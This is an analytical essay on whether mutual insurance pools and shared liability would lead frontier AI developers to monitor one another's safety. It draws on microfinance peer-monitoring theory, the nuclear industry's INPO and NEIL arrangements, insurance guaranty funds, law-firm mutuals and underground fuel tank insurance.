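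### Rules that developers do not write

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, objects to leaving the rules to AI companies. At a G7 summit in June 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led body to set standards for AI. Wheeler's response for Brookings, *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), recommends accepting the offer, but with governments and civil society helping to set the standards and somebody enforcing them. His models include the international rules on bank capital, which national regulators enforce, and those on money laundering, under which countries that do not comply risk being blacklisted.

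Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, argues that President Trump's AI accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concludes that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, went further, calling self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure", according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

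These critics were discussing voluntary promises, and a compulsory mutual would have much more power over its members. But the members' board would still decide most of the mutual's conditions. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects to developers having that control. It proposes letting them advise on safety standards but not write them, because they might benefit from weak ones.

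Adding a public supervisor might not stop a self-regulator from going easy on its members. FINRA, the stockbrokers' self-regulator, has such a supervisor, but Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) cites an analysis suggesting that FINRA has been lenient. The analysts used public records of client complaints, regulatory events and ties to brokers from expelled firms to identify at least 13 brokerages that they thought FINRA should have flagged. This is modest evidence, since it rests on outsiders' judgement of a small number of firms.

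Wheeler's Brookings article also discusses harms that an insurer has no reason to prevent, such as lost jobs, discrimination and companies' control over computing power. A mutual would have reason to prevent a harm only if a court might make its members pay for it. Trout accepts this limit, and says that insurance always works poorly for harms that are spread thinly or have no clear cause. That is a good reason not to treat a mutual as a substitute for regulation, but it doesn't rule out using one for catastrophes.

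The best reply to Wheeler is that officials understand the models less well than developers do. Schwarcz and Wolff, who also favour public rules, concede that regulators face many of the same problems as insurers in deciding which safeguards to require. They argue for the state mainly because it can compel firms to report what went wrong. In 2002 California passed the first US law on reporting data breaches, but Congress did not require wider reporting of cyber incidents until 2022. Schwarcz and Wolff think officials wasted much of that time waiting for insurers to collect the data. They welcome SB 53, a 2025 California law that requires large AI companies to report their risks and safeguards, and so does Trout, because insurers could use the information too.

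A successful mutual might weaken public regulation. If it employed most of the independent experts, the government might never develop its own expertise. Trout takes this danger seriously but answers that private and public rules can support each other. Car insurers, for example, helped develop crash ratings and then lobbied the government to require airbags.

Insurers can also save money by lobbying against wider liability. Trout cites a study of the US liability reforms of the 1970s and 1980s that found surprisingly little sign of insurers' influence. That finding is less reassuring for a mutual whose owners are the likely defendants, because they would want weaker liability for their own sake as well as the insurer's, and they are among the richest companies in the world.

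### Where the critics disagree

All these critics want the law to require developers to do more than they would choose to, and none would rely on a developer's own account of its safety. Trout agrees with them on both points. The critics differ over what makes a good checker. Weil thinks an insurer will check more carefully than an auditor because the insurer pays for its own mistakes. Schwarcz and Wolff expect an insurer to check only as carefully as it must to stay solvent. Wheeler is more concerned with whose interests the checker serves, since even a strict insurer serves its owners.

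Evidence could settle part of the dispute among Weil, Trout, and Schwarcz and Wolff. If an insurer charged two developers of similar size very different premiums because of their safety practices, and the one that paid more went on to have more accidents, Schwarcz and Wolff would be wrong about pricing. The test would have to rely on fairly small accidents, because catastrophes are too rare.

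## Why a shared bill might, or might not, make rivals monitor each other

Friedman and Trout both expect developers that share the cost of disasters to check one another's safety and pressure the careless ones. Economists call this peer monitoring, and they developed much of the theory around 1990 to explain why a bank that lent to poor villagers in Bangladesh was nearly always repaid.

### Lending to neighbours

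The Grameen Bank lent to groups of about five people who were responsible for one another's debts. If one member defaulted, the others could not borrow again until the group had repaid the debt. Loans averaged about $70, and about 2% defaulted, compared with 60% to 70% at some other lenders.

*Peer Monitoring and Credit Markets* (Stiglitz, 1990) explains how shared liability can lead borrowers to monitor each other. A borrower can put a loan into a safe project or a gamble, and the bank cannot see which. The borrower keeps the winnings if the gamble succeeds, but the bank loses its money if it fails. The bank therefore keeps loans small, because larger ones make gambling more attractive. If a neighbour cosigns the loan and owes the bank something after a default, the two have a reason to choose safe projects together, and the bank can lend them more. Stiglitz proved that when the cosigner's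 payment is small, the borrowers gain more from the larger loan than they lose from the extra risk.

The proof assumes that neighbours learn about each other simply by living close together, and that the lender can undo a gamble once someone reports it. Rival developers are in nearly the opposite position. OpenAI's engineers could judge Google DeepMind's safety tests better than most insurers, but they cannot see those tests.

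People who have insurance often also promise to help one another after a loss. In *Moral Hazard and Nonmarket Institutions*, Arnott and Stiglitz (1991) argue that these promises do harm if people know no more about each other's precautions than the insurer does, but are beneficial if they can observe each other's efforts perfectly.

Varian (1989), in *Monitoring Agents with Other Agents*, reaches a similar conclusion from the point of view of whoever sets the terms, such as a bank or a regulator. The bank keeps people careful by making each of them bear part of their own losses. If they insure one another against that part, they undo the incentive. A law that made each developer bear the first $200 million of any loss would likewise achieve little if the developers agreed to share that amount too.

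Similar reasoning may explain why mutuals exist. Smith and Stutzer (1995), in *A Theory of Mutual Formation and Moral Hazard*, argue from the history of insurance that mutuals arose as an efficient response to moral hazard combined with uncertainty about losses across the whole group. Frontier developers have both problems. Trout, citing Henry Hansmann's 1985 work on who owns insurers, adds that an insurer owned by its members shares more of their interests and knows more about them than an outside insurer does. Smith and Stutzer think that gaps in information explain more about the contracts mutuals offer than conflicts among owners, managers and customers do. If so, developers who withheld information from their own insurer would benefit much less from owning it.

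Experimental evidence also suggests that peer monitoring may be unnecessary. Karlan and Giné, in *Peer Monitoring and Enforcement*, studied a bank in the Philippines that removed group liability from randomly selected groups of borrowers. After three years, defaults had not increased and the groups had grown. The bank seems to have been as good at monitoring borrowers as their neighbours had been. But the bank had originally screened these borrowers in groups, so their neighbours may already have kept out the worst risks.

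### Who would pay for the checking?

Suppose that A, one of five developers in a pool, has a security weakness that adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of a $10 billion loss. This raises the pool's expected loss by $100 million a year. For simplicity, assume that the other four developers split the whole bill equally. Each would then save $25 million a year on average if A fixed the weakness.

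If finding the weakness and getting A to fix it costs $40 million a year, the four would gain $60 million together, but none would do it alone. If it costs $20 million, any of them could profit by doing it, but each would rather keep the full $25 million by letting a rival pay.

If the four cannot coordinate, B should investigate only when there is at least an 80% chance that C, D and E all do nothing, because the $20 million cost is 80% of the $25 million B stands to save. If all four reason the same way, the only stable outcome is that each investigates with a probability of about 7%, which leaves a 74% chance that nobody does. If investigating cost only $5 million, that chance would fall to 12%.

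A pool of 90 members would do much worse. An investigation would save each of the other 89 about $1.1 million, so none would pay $5 million for it, even though it would be worth $100 million to the group. Even if it cost $1 million, there would be an 89% chance that nobody investigated. Stiglitz warns of the same problem in large lending groups, and adds that nobody wants the ill will that comes from reporting a neighbour.

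The pool could instead hire a central inspector and charge every member for it.

| | Pool of 5 | Pool of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Members sharing the cost of A's weakness | 4 | 89 |
| Most that one of them would spend alone | $25 million | $1.1 million |
| Most that is worth spending together | $100 million | $100 million |
| Each one's share of a $40 million inspection | $10 million | $450,000 |
| Each one's gain after paying that share | $15 million | $670,000 |

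With a central inspector, the size of the pool no longer matters much, because every member gains by paying its share. This also avoids duplication, since the inspector needs to check each member only once. If developers all checked each other, five would carry out 20 inspections and 90 would carry out 8,010. However, a member that could refuse to pay would still benefit from the inspections, so the fee has to be compulsory. A mutual can include the fee in its premium, but a law that only charges developers after a disaster would leave them to organise and fund the inspector themselves.

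For frontier developers, then, free-riding is a problem but probably not the worst one. A stake of $25 million a year would pay for many engineers, and the stake could be larger. In the earlier example of a 1% yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster, shared residual liability would cost A's four rivals an average of $150 million a year each. A pool with so few members would find it harder to pay for a disaster, but its members could watch one another more easily.

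Reinsurance would weaken the developers' motive to monitor each other. If outside reinsurers covered 93% of the loss, roughly their share of the Dali claim, A's weakness would cost each of the other four only $1.75 million a year. The four would have more reason to act if the reinsurers noticed the weakness and raised their prices.

### A member bears less of its own loss

Sharing also affects how careful A is. Without a pool, a developer that could afford the $10 billion loss would bear all of it, so it would be willing to spend up to $100 million a year to fix the weakness. In a pool that pays from the start of a loss, it bears only the part it has agreed to keep, plus an equal share of the rest. von Bieberstein, Feess and colleagues (2017), in *Moral Hazard, Risk Sharing, and the Optimal Pool Size*, call this total the effective share. If a member keeps a fraction α of its loss and n members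 split the remainder, the effective share is

β = α + (1 − α)/n

If A keeps 10% of its own loss and a pool of five, including A, splits the rest equally, A pays 10% plus a fifth of the remaining 90%, or 28%. In a pool of 90, it pays 11%.

In the pool of five, A would therefore spend at most $28 million a year on the weakness, and each of the others would save $18 million if A fixed it. Suppose a repair costs $60 million. A would have made it without the pool, but now it is worth making only if the others contribute, and they first have to find out about the weakness. If they don't contribute, the pool has made A more dangerous. The pool is better than no pool only if peer monitoring more than makes up for this lost care.

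A pool of 90 could restore A's effective share to 28% by making A keep 27% of its loss instead of 10%. Von Bieberstein and colleagues show that, for most kinds of cautious people, this would still leave A taking slightly less care, because a larger pool spares its members the worst years and each fears its own loss a little less. They still find that larger pools are always better if members keep enough of their own losses, because the benefit of spreading the risk outweighs the weaker incentive to take care. In their model, members are identical, losses are independent, courts enforce contracts perfectly, and nobody can observe anyone else's care, so it is a poor guide to whether five unequal developers should share losses from disasters that might hit several of them at once.

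Sharing the bill doesn't weaken developer A's incentive to prevent accidents if the other developers pay only after A has paid all it can, as under Friedman's simplest rule. Trout's mutual would pay before that point, but only up to about $2 billion. It would weaken A's incentive to prevent a $1 billion accident, but a $100 billion disaster would still cost A everything it had. Its members would therefore need to watch each other most closely for risks of accidents small enough for the mutual to cover.

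Trout expects the worst moral hazard from national compensation funds such as the US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, whose main income is a fixed charge on each barrel of oil. Careful and careless companies pay the same rate, as they would under an AI charge based only on computing power.

### What a rival would need

To restrain A, the other developers would need:

- access to A's models, including unreleased ones, and its records of tests and incidents
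- people who can tell a serious danger from a harmless fault
- a penalty that would cost A more than fixing the problem.

Developers already employ people who could inspect a rival's work. Getting access is much harder, partly because developer A would be showing its secrets to competitors and partly because it could not trust their motives. Competitor B would save $25 million a year if A fixed its weakness, but might earn $200 million in extra sales if A delayed its next model by a month. B would therefore gain more from a false alarm that delayed the model than from a true one that only led to a fix. A would expect this and might dismiss B's warnings even when they were right. A could more safely admit an independent inspector that was bound to keep its secrets, which is another argument for a central inspector.

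B might also be afraid to inspect A. Trout notes that courts can hold insurers liable when they take on serious safety work for their customers, which discourages insurers from doing it. If B's engineers inspected A and missed a flaw that later caused harm, the victims might sue B as well. A law that made A the only possible defendant would remove that risk.

Penalties depend on how the pool is set up. If a mutual charged A the full $100 million a year that its weakness added to expected losses, A would make any repair that cost less. The mutual could also expel A. Shared residual liability gives the other developers a reason to restrain A but no right to inspect or punish it, so they would have to negotiate those powers separately. Under that rule, if a mutual expelled A and A could still operate, the others would still owe damages for its disasters but would lose their influence over it.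 Expulsion works much better if a developer without cover has to stop operating, as under Trout's mandate.

A penalty must also matter to a developer that is trying to win a race. Che, in *Joint Liability and Peer Monitoring under Group Lending*, finds that free-riding is likely to outweigh the benefits of joint liability if a group borrows only once, but that members can credibly threaten to punish one another later if the borrowing goes on indefinitely. A developers' pool would renew its cover every year, which might make such threats credible, but some developers may not expect the competition to last. Suppose developer A could gain $300 million by skipping an agreed test, and the pool would then raise A's premium by $50 million a year. If A expected to need the pool for ten years, the extra premiums would total $500 million and deter it. If A expected the race to end in three years, they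 would total only $150 million, and A would skip the test.

Friedman quotes Elon Musk as an example of the pressure to race. Musk described holding back on AI and humanoid robots until he decided that they would arrive with or without him, and said it was now "pedal to the metal". Trout thinks that for many start-ups, falling behind is a more vivid threat than a rare lawsuit. A developer in that position is unlikely to open its models to inspection unless every rival has to do the same, which would probably take a law.

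Help might work better than threats. Varian compares a monitor who lowers the cost of good behaviour by a dollar with one who raises the cost of bad behaviour by a dollar, and shows that the first is worth more to the bank or regulator. Both make good behaviour relatively more attractive, but lowering its cost also makes people more willing to take part. This would matter most in a voluntary pool, because A could leave. If B lent A engineers to repair the weakness, A would have less reason to leave, but B would have to be confident that the engineers were not also helping A build a better product.

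Grameen's borrowers also had the advantage of choosing their own groups. Stiglitz expects the safest borrowers to join together, leaving the riskier ones to form other groups. Frontier AI developers couldn't choose their partners in a compulsory pool that included all of them, and would have few to choose from in a voluntary one.

Members who can freely choose each other may still let in bad risks. In one of Varian's examples, a bank interviews one member of each group at random and lends to the whole group if that person seems reliable. Suppose four good borrowers each want $100, and a bad one offers to split a $100 loan among them if they let him join. Each would gain $25, but only if the bank interviews a good borrower, which has an 80% chance of happening. If each good borrower expects a profit of $50, accepting the bribe is worth 80% of $75, or $60, so they accept. If each expects a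 profit of $150, accepting is worth only 80% of $175, or $140, so they refuse. Developers might similarly tolerate a reckless rival that offered them something valuable, such as cheap computing power, unless they stood to lose more from a failed inspection.

### Saving money by hiding harm

Members of a pool save money when accidents become rarer, but also when victims fail to win damages. As Trout points out, a firm can reduce its liability by destroying records of its negligence, without making anyone safer.

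Sharing the bill would give developers a reason to keep quiet about one another's failures. For example, C might discover that A's model caused $1 billion of losses that nobody has traced to it. Without a pool, C might expose A and win $50 million of business from A's customers. If the five developers split all damages equally, exposing A would cost C $200 million, so C would do better to say nothing. The public would then not hear from some of the people best able to recognise what had gone wrong. Developers might protect one another even without a shared bill, because they share a reputation. When a lawsuit over Three Mile Island began to reveal damaging information, other nuclear plant owners pressed for a settlement, according to Trout.

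An agreement among members to hide each other's risk-taking does less damage in village lending than in an insurance pool for AI developers. Stiglitz assumes that neighbours who gamble with their loans will agree not to report each other. Joint liability still works because the bank notices when a loan is not repaid and can collect from the cosigner. A victim of an AI system may never learn that the system was involved, so the pool may never receive a claim.

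The members would also have reason to fight valid claims harder. Suppose A could settle one for $50 million, but settling would encourage further claims that cost each of the five developers, including A, $20 million. A could instead defeat the claim by spending $80 million on a legal defence. On its own, A would settle, because that would cost it $70 million in total. The pool would pay for the defence, because settling would cost its members $150 million. Any single insurer that covered the whole industry would make the same calculation, but a mutual's members would also control much of the evidence.

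Negligence law also gives the pool a reason to keep safety standards low, because courts mostly compare a firm with its industry instead of asking whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it prevented. Suppose a new safety test would cost each of five developers $20 million a year and prevent an average of $50 million of harm a year at each. The test is clearly worthwhile, but if no developer runs it, the pool will probably owe nothing for the harm. If B starts to run it, the other four may begin to look negligent, and the pool could owe up to $200 million a year for their accidents. B's share would be up to $40 million, on top of the cost of the test. The members would therefore prefer that B didn't start.

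Developers might also avoid teaching one another about safety. Varian describes workers who would each pay to learn a better technique from a more productive colleague. Once they have all learned it, the employer knows what they can do and sets terms that leave them no better off than before. Similarly, if every developer knows how to use a safeguard, courts could come to expect all of them to have it.

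Under strict liability, the pool would owe the $250 million in any case. Its members could save $150 million a year by all adopting the test, the same amount the public would gain. B could run it first without making its rivals look careless, and sharing a better technique would reduce everyone's bill.

But strict liability would still leave members with an incentive to hide accidents, and could strengthen it. The pool would owe damages for every accident that victims traced to a member, even if nobody was at fault. Members would want A to tell them about its accidents, so that they could avoid the same mistakes, but they would not want A to tell the public. A pool could therefore lead developers to disclose less to the public, even as they shared more with one another. To prevent this secrecy, the law would have to make developers report incidents to an authority outside the pool, and forbid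 the pool from paying the fines of those that did not.

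## What happened in industries that already share the bill

American nuclear operators have inspected one another's plants since 1980, which makes them the obvious precedent for an AI pool. A post on the blog aashishreddy argues that retrospective premiums gave every operator a stake in the others' safety, and that this partly explains why they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which runs the inspections. The inspections appear to have worked, but the evidence that the premiums led to them is weak. Insurance companies owe a similar charge when a competitor fails, yet there is little sign that they have monitored one another.

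### How nuclear operators inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. That October, the presidential commission on the accident told the industry to police its own standards, in addition to obeying a stricter regulator. In December the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a nonprofit. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described INPO's methods in 2011, while considering whether oil companies should copy them.

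At that time 26 companies ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from operators for 18 to 24 months, and the rest joined for a single inspection and could not be employees of the plant's owner. The team studied the plant's data for two weeks, spent two weeks on the site, and took another week or two to write and review its findings. It watched crews respond to simulated emergencies and judged training and management as well as equipment. INPO avoided checklists because it did not want plants to treat safety as a matter of ticking boxes.

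INPO then gave each site a grade from 1, the best, to 5. About 40% of sites received a 1, 40% to 50% a 2, and 10% to 15% a 3 or 4. A 5 meant problems serious enough to shut the plant, and no site had received one since the late 1980s. Once a year, INPO's president gathered the operators' chief executives in a private room and showed them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain why at that meeting. At a dinner for a wider audience, INPO named and congratulated only the sites with a 1.

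*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), the first detailed history of the nuclear industry's change after Three Mile Island, reports that one chief executive called this "management by embarrassment". The executive thought it worked because people who had risen to run a large company were too proud to look like poor performers in front of their peers. The meetings also led executives to offer help, sometimes by lending staff to a struggling plant. Lending staff did them little harm because most of them did not compete for the same customers.

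Embarrassment did not always work. INPO needed more than three years, and a regulator with the power to close plants, to overcome resistance from one member, Philadelphia Electric. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the company's Peach Bottom plant, including workers asleep on the job. The company held out despite repeated inspections, letters and meetings. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) eventually ordered the plant to shut, and a panel of industry experts assembled by INPO condemned the company's plan for restarting it. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

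INPO also had to choose between candour and openness. It originally sent its report on each plant to the whole industry. Rees read dozens of these reports and found them tactful to the point of evasion, because chief executives worried about putting harsh criticism in writing. INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) reports that James Ellis, a later chief executive of INPO, said this led to franker discussions. INPO still shares useful lessons with other operators without naming the plant, and it tells the NRC about serious problems at particular sites.

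The public never sees INPO's grades. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has complained that some inspections were not sceptical enough and has asked whether a body that operators fund can be impartial. An AI pool would face the same complaint. But INPO's experience suggests a workable compromise on secrecy, in which the inspector keeps most findings from competitors and the public but reports the worst ones to a regulator.

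Inspections on this scale were not very expensive. INPO had about 400 employees in 2010, including about 60 on long-term loan from its members, and it matched the industry's salaries so that its staff would be at least as expert as the people they inspected. Its budget was $99 million, or a little under $1 million per reactor. Split among five AI developers, the same budget would be about $20 million a year each, though it would pay for far fewer AI researchers than nuclear engineers.

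### How the insurers use the inspections

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the plant operators' mutual insurer, gives its members a financial reason to take the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations' (INPO) grades seriously. Sites with the best grades pay lower premiums. NEIL's staff may visit INPO at least once a year to read the grades but cannot take copies. NEIL also requires its members to belong to INPO or show that they have arranged equally good oversight. No member had left INPO by 2011, and the National Commission expected that if one did, NEIL's board would quickly discuss cancelling that member's cover.

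Trout wants a similar arrangement for AI, in which rivals set conditions through an insurer they own. NEIL has only a few dozen members, yet AM Best rates it A, which meets the financial strength requirement in Trout's mandate. The agency warns, however, that two losses at the full policy limit could put NEIL under stress.

But NEIL mainly covers its members' own losses, such as damage to a plant, the cost of decontaminating it and the income lost while it is shut. An accident that threatens the public will usually wreck the reactor first, so an owner that protects its property also protects its neighbours. AI developers have much less of this incentive to prevent harm to the public. A model that helped someone make a pathogen would leave the developer's data centres undamaged, so a mutual for AI developers would have to create the incentive itself.

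American Nuclear Insurers, the joint underwriting association, covers harm to the public. There have been too few accidents to calculate premiums statistically, so its underwriters use their judgement, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021). They consider the reactor's design, size, location, containment and operating record, with size and location usually mattering most. A plant receives a credit or a charge according to how its record compares with other plants' records. In 2019 the average premium was $987,000 for a site with one reactor and $1.5 million for a site with two reactors, which share a single policy limit.

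Much of this information comes from the association's own inspections, which supplement those of INPO and the NRC, according to American Nuclear Insurers' *Engineering for Safety*. The association's engineers also recommend ways to make losses less likely and less severe. *Insurance and the public–private management of risk* (Gudgel, 2023) presents evidence that nuclear insurance premiums are related to measures of plant safety. Gudgel's dissertation, *Insurance as a Private Sector Regulator and Promoter of Security and Safety* (2022), draws on case studies of nuclear power, pollution and cyberattacks on health care, and concludes that insurance can make firms safer.

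However, a link between premiums and safety does not show that the premiums improved safety, because an insurer that charged unsafe plants more would produce the same pattern even if no owner responded. The sums also look too small to drive many decisions. Taylor and Wolak put the wholesale price of electricity around 2011 at $50 to $60 per megawatt-hour, and a nuclear plant's running costs at about $15. At a price of $55, a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns $40,000 an hour above its running costs, or $960,000 a day. If a poor record doubled the premium at a site with one reactor, the increase would cost the owner about as much as one day's unplanned shutdown. The inspectors' advice and the threat of losing compulsory cover probably matter more than the premium.

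Operators also share some liability costs through the insurers, apart from the retrospective premium. American Nuclear Insurers holds about 75% of each premium in reserve for ten years, then refunds part of it according to the claims record of all its policyholders. An accident at one plant can therefore reduce the refunds of all the others. By 2018 the insurer had returned $782 million, about 62% of the reserve premiums paid from 1957 to 2008. NEIL, the operators' mutual, also reinsures part of every liability policy. Its share in 2019 was 27.1%, so a loss at that year's $450 million limit would have cost it about $122 million.

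### Did the plants become safer?

American nuclear plants became much more reliable after Three Mile Island. In the early 1970s they produced less than half the electricity they could have produced at full power all year, and by 2010 they produced almost 91% of it. This measures output more than safety, although a plant that often breaks down is likely to be dangerous too.

Evidence on breakdowns is more useful. Taylor and Wolak cite a 1996 study by David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell of how long every US nuclear plant ran between unplanned outages. At any given moment, a running plant was significantly less likely to suffer an outage after Three Mile Island than before it. The risk had been falling at each plant since it opened, but it fell faster after the accident, and it fell most at the plants that had been worst. Pressure from executives on the laggards could explain this pattern. But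 the worst plants might have improved most anyway, both because some had merely been unlucky and because they had more obvious faults to fix.

INPO's own index of plant performance, which combines output with measures such as automatic emergency shutdowns, almost doubled between 1995 and 2004. The National Commission also reports fewer emergency shutdowns and a sixfold fall since the 1980s in what it calls collective radiation accident rates.

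INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but nobody can say how much, because every operator joined and researchers have no similar plants outside INPO to compare. Several other changes also made plants more reliable. The NRC tightened its oversight, and the industry's research institute developed standard safety guidelines. Experienced companies took over plants from weaker ones, and the number of operators fell from 45 in 1995 to about 25 by 2012. State regulators began to let owners earn more when their plants ran more of the time, and owners in some states began selling electricity at market prices, which also rewarded them for keeping plants running.

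### Did the retrospective premium lead to the inspections?

The order of events counts against the claim that it did.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1975 | Congress creates a retrospective premium of up to $5 million per reactor |
| March 1979 | Accident at Three Mile Island |
| December 1979 | Operators found INPO |
| 1980 | Operators found NEIL |
| 1984 | INPO begins to press Peach Bottom's owner |
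| 1988 | Congress raises the maximum premium to $63 million per reactor |

Congress created the premium more than three years before the accident, but in that time operators did not set up a system for checking one another. Officials told Rees that each company had behaved like an "island unto itself" during that period. The insurers' refund plan had given operators a smaller shared stake since 1957, but it had not led them to set up such a system either.

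The premium was also small. Five million dollars in 1979 was worth about $18 million in 2019 money, which a 1,000-megawatt reactor could earn in less than three weeks at the electricity prices above. An operator would have owed it only if damages exceeded the site's insurance, and the accident at Three Mile Island used about half of that insurance. INPO also began pressing Peach Bottom's owner before Congress raised the premium, and by 1988 it had been doing so for more than three years.

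A defender of the premium could argue that companies didn't take it seriously until an accident showed that they might really have to pay. That may be partly true, but it would mean that the premium needed a near-disaster before it could do any good, and a major purpose of charging AI developers is to prevent the first disaster.

The operators gave a different reason. Walter McCarthy, the chief executive of Detroit Edison, told other executives at the time that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". Taylor and Wolak take this to mean that another accident could end the whole industry. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* similarly says the industry supports INPO because it recognizes that one company's actions affect all the others. Trout, in the 2024 paper on nuclear liability, credits peer pressure, fragile public trust and the constant threat of regulation. None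 of them mentions the retrospective premium as a cause.

Fear of closure is a convincing explanation because electricity companies had other ways to generate power, and voters who lost confidence in reactors could demand that governments close them. Several European countries decided to abandon nuclear power after the Fukushima disaster. Taylor and Wolak contrast this with banking, where one firm's failure can also hurt the rest. Governments cannot close the whole banking industry because the economy depends on it, and banks did little to restrain one another's risk-taking before the 2008 financial crisis.

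The regulator mattered too. INPO cannot close a plant, but its members know that the NRC can. Industries that policed themselves without a strong regulator have done much worse. The National Commission gives three examples:

- In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Its chairman ended the programme four years later and called it "fundamentally flawed".
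- Electricity companies that had opposed government rules on coal ash followed a voluntary plan instead. In 2008 an earthen dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash.
- The American Petroleum Institute wrote many of the safety standards for offshore drilling while also lobbying against regulation. An industry representative said its standards had come to express the "lowest common denominator", meaning what almost every company could already achieve.

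Offshore drilling also allows a rough comparison of regulators. From 2004 to 2009, workers in US waters died at more than four times the rate of those in European waters, even though many of the same companies operated in both. The National Commission attributes the gap to differences in regulation and safety culture, since the work was similar.

Reputation and regulation therefore explain the nuclear industry's behaviour better than the retrospective premium does, though the premium may have helped a little. A small, remote charge did not make companies monitor one another. In the earlier example of Friedman's scheme, four developers would each owe between $6 billion and $24 billion after a rival's disaster, far more than any reactor owner faced in 1979. The nuclear industry's history doesn't show how companies would respond to a charge that could ruin them.

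### Insurers that pay for failed competitors

Friedman models shared residual liability on state guaranty funds, which provide a more direct test because they charge surviving insurers only after a competitor has failed (*The Moral Hazard of Insuring the Insurers*). If a shared bill is enough to produce peer monitoring, insurers should have started watching their weaker competitors once states created these funds.

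There is also a reason to expect the opposite. Before a state has a fund, customers may avoid an insurer that looks likely to fail. Once the fund exists, they can buy the cheapest policy without worrying, because the fund will pay their claims up to its limits, so a reckless insurer loses fewer customers.

Mayers, Lee and Smith (1996), in *Guaranty Funds and Risktaking*, compared the investments of property and liability insurers before and after states created guaranty funds. States did this at different times between 1969 and 1982, which helps to separate the effect of the funds from changes in the national economy. This is harder in studies of bank deposit insurance, because Congress introduced it across the country at once. They found that insurers' investments became riskier after a state created a fund, and concluded that the way states organised the funds gave insurers bad incentives.

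Downs and Sommer (1999) tested the same question differently in *Monitoring, Ownership, and Risk-Taking*. They found that, among insurers with publicly traded shares, those whose managers owned more of the company took more risk. Managers with large shareholdings gain the most when a gamble succeeds, so this fits the idea that the funds subsidise gambling better than the idea that competitors were keeping one another in check.

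Insurers often grew rapidly before they failed, a warning sign that their competitors could have noticed. More than a third of the property and casualty companies that failed had increased their premium income by over 50% in the previous two years, according to NBER's *State Guaranty Funds Encourage Insurers to Take Excessive Risks* (1997). An insurer in trouble can raise cash quickly by selling policies too cheaply, because premiums arrive before most claims. Many healthy companies also grow fast, so rapid growth does not prove that an insurer is in trouble, but it should have given the companies that would pay for a failure a good reason to ask questions.

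Insurers had little to gain from checking on their competitors. Most states limit what a guaranty fund can charge an insurer in one year, usually to 2% of its premiums or less, and let the insurer recover much of the cost through higher prices or lower taxes. A state may also have hundreds of insurers, so each would pay only a small share of the cost of a failure and could leave the checking to others. The funds also give insurers no right to inspect a competitor, which is the job of state regulators.

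Friedman's scheme would avoid some of these weaknesses. A handful of developers would each owe a large share and could not pass it on to taxpayers. The funds charge insurers by the amount of business they do, whereas Friedman wants to charge developers by risk. Lee and Smith, in *Property-Casualty Insurance Guaranty Funds And Insurer Vulnerability To Misfortune*, suggest a similar reform for the funds themselves, so that insurers would gain less by understating their future claims. However, Friedman's scheme, like the funds, includes no right to inspect, which is the funds' most important weakness.

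The extra risk-taking may be less of a concern for AI. Guaranty funds encourage it largely because customers stop caring whether their insurer is sound. The victims of an AI catastrophe may never have been the developer's customers, in which case they could not have restrained the developer by buying from someone else. Lenders and business customers could restrain it, but an early payment from rivals would protect them only if it kept the developer out of bankruptcy.

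Mayers and colleagues also found that the increase in risk was statistically significant only for stock insurers. A stock insurer's shareholders keep the profits when a risky investment succeeds, while the fund bears part of the loss when it fails. A mutual's members have less to gain from taking that risk. The finding gives only modest support to Trout's preference for a mutual, because a result that is not significant for mutuals does not prove that they behaved differently from stock insurers. These mutuals also insured ordinary households and businesses, which do not inspect one another.

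### Law firms and fuel tanks

Large American law firms compete fiercely for clients and partners, yet many belong to mutuals that insure them against malpractice claims. Tom Baker and Rick Swedloff studied these mutuals in *Mutually Assured Protection Among Large U.S. Law Firms* (2017), using interviews and public documents. They found that nearly half of the largest firms belonged to one. Members had to contribute capital and their partners' time, and tell the mutual about their finances, management, strategic plans and malpractice claims, although commercial insurers would have covered them and asked for much less.

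This is encouraging for a developers' mutual, because it shows that rivals will give sensitive information to an insurer they own even when no law or industry-wide disaster forces them to. But interviews are better evidence of why firms join a mutual than of whether its members make fewer mistakes. Law firms also risk less by sharing than AI developers would. A competitor that learned how a law firm checks for conflicts of interest would gain little, while a developer that learned how a rival trains its models might save months of work. And malpractice claims are common enough for a mutual to learn from them every year.

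Underground fuel tanks provide the clearest evidence that how a shared fund charges its members affects how often accidents happen. Petrol stations in the United States must show that they can pay to clean up leaks. Many states met this requirement for them by creating a public fund, which usually charged careful and careless owners the same. Michigan's fund ran out of money in the 1990s, and station owners had to buy insurance from private companies, which charged more for tanks that were likely to leak.

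*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White, 2011) followed individual stations over 14 years and compared Michigan, which made this change, with places that had kept their public funds. The switch to private insurance reduced leaks by over 20%, which the paper estimated as more than 3,000 fewer leaks in Michigan in eight years. Some owners may have hidden small leaks to avoid a higher premium, but this is still much stronger evidence than any available for nuclear power, because it compares similar businesses under different rules.

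The study supports Trout's warning about compensation funds that charge everyone the same. It provides no evidence for peer monitoring, because station owners did not inspect one another in either system. The private insurers did well because they could see what made a tank dangerous, such as its age and construction, and because leaks were common enough to show whether their assessments were right. An insurer of AI catastrophes could not check its assessments this way.

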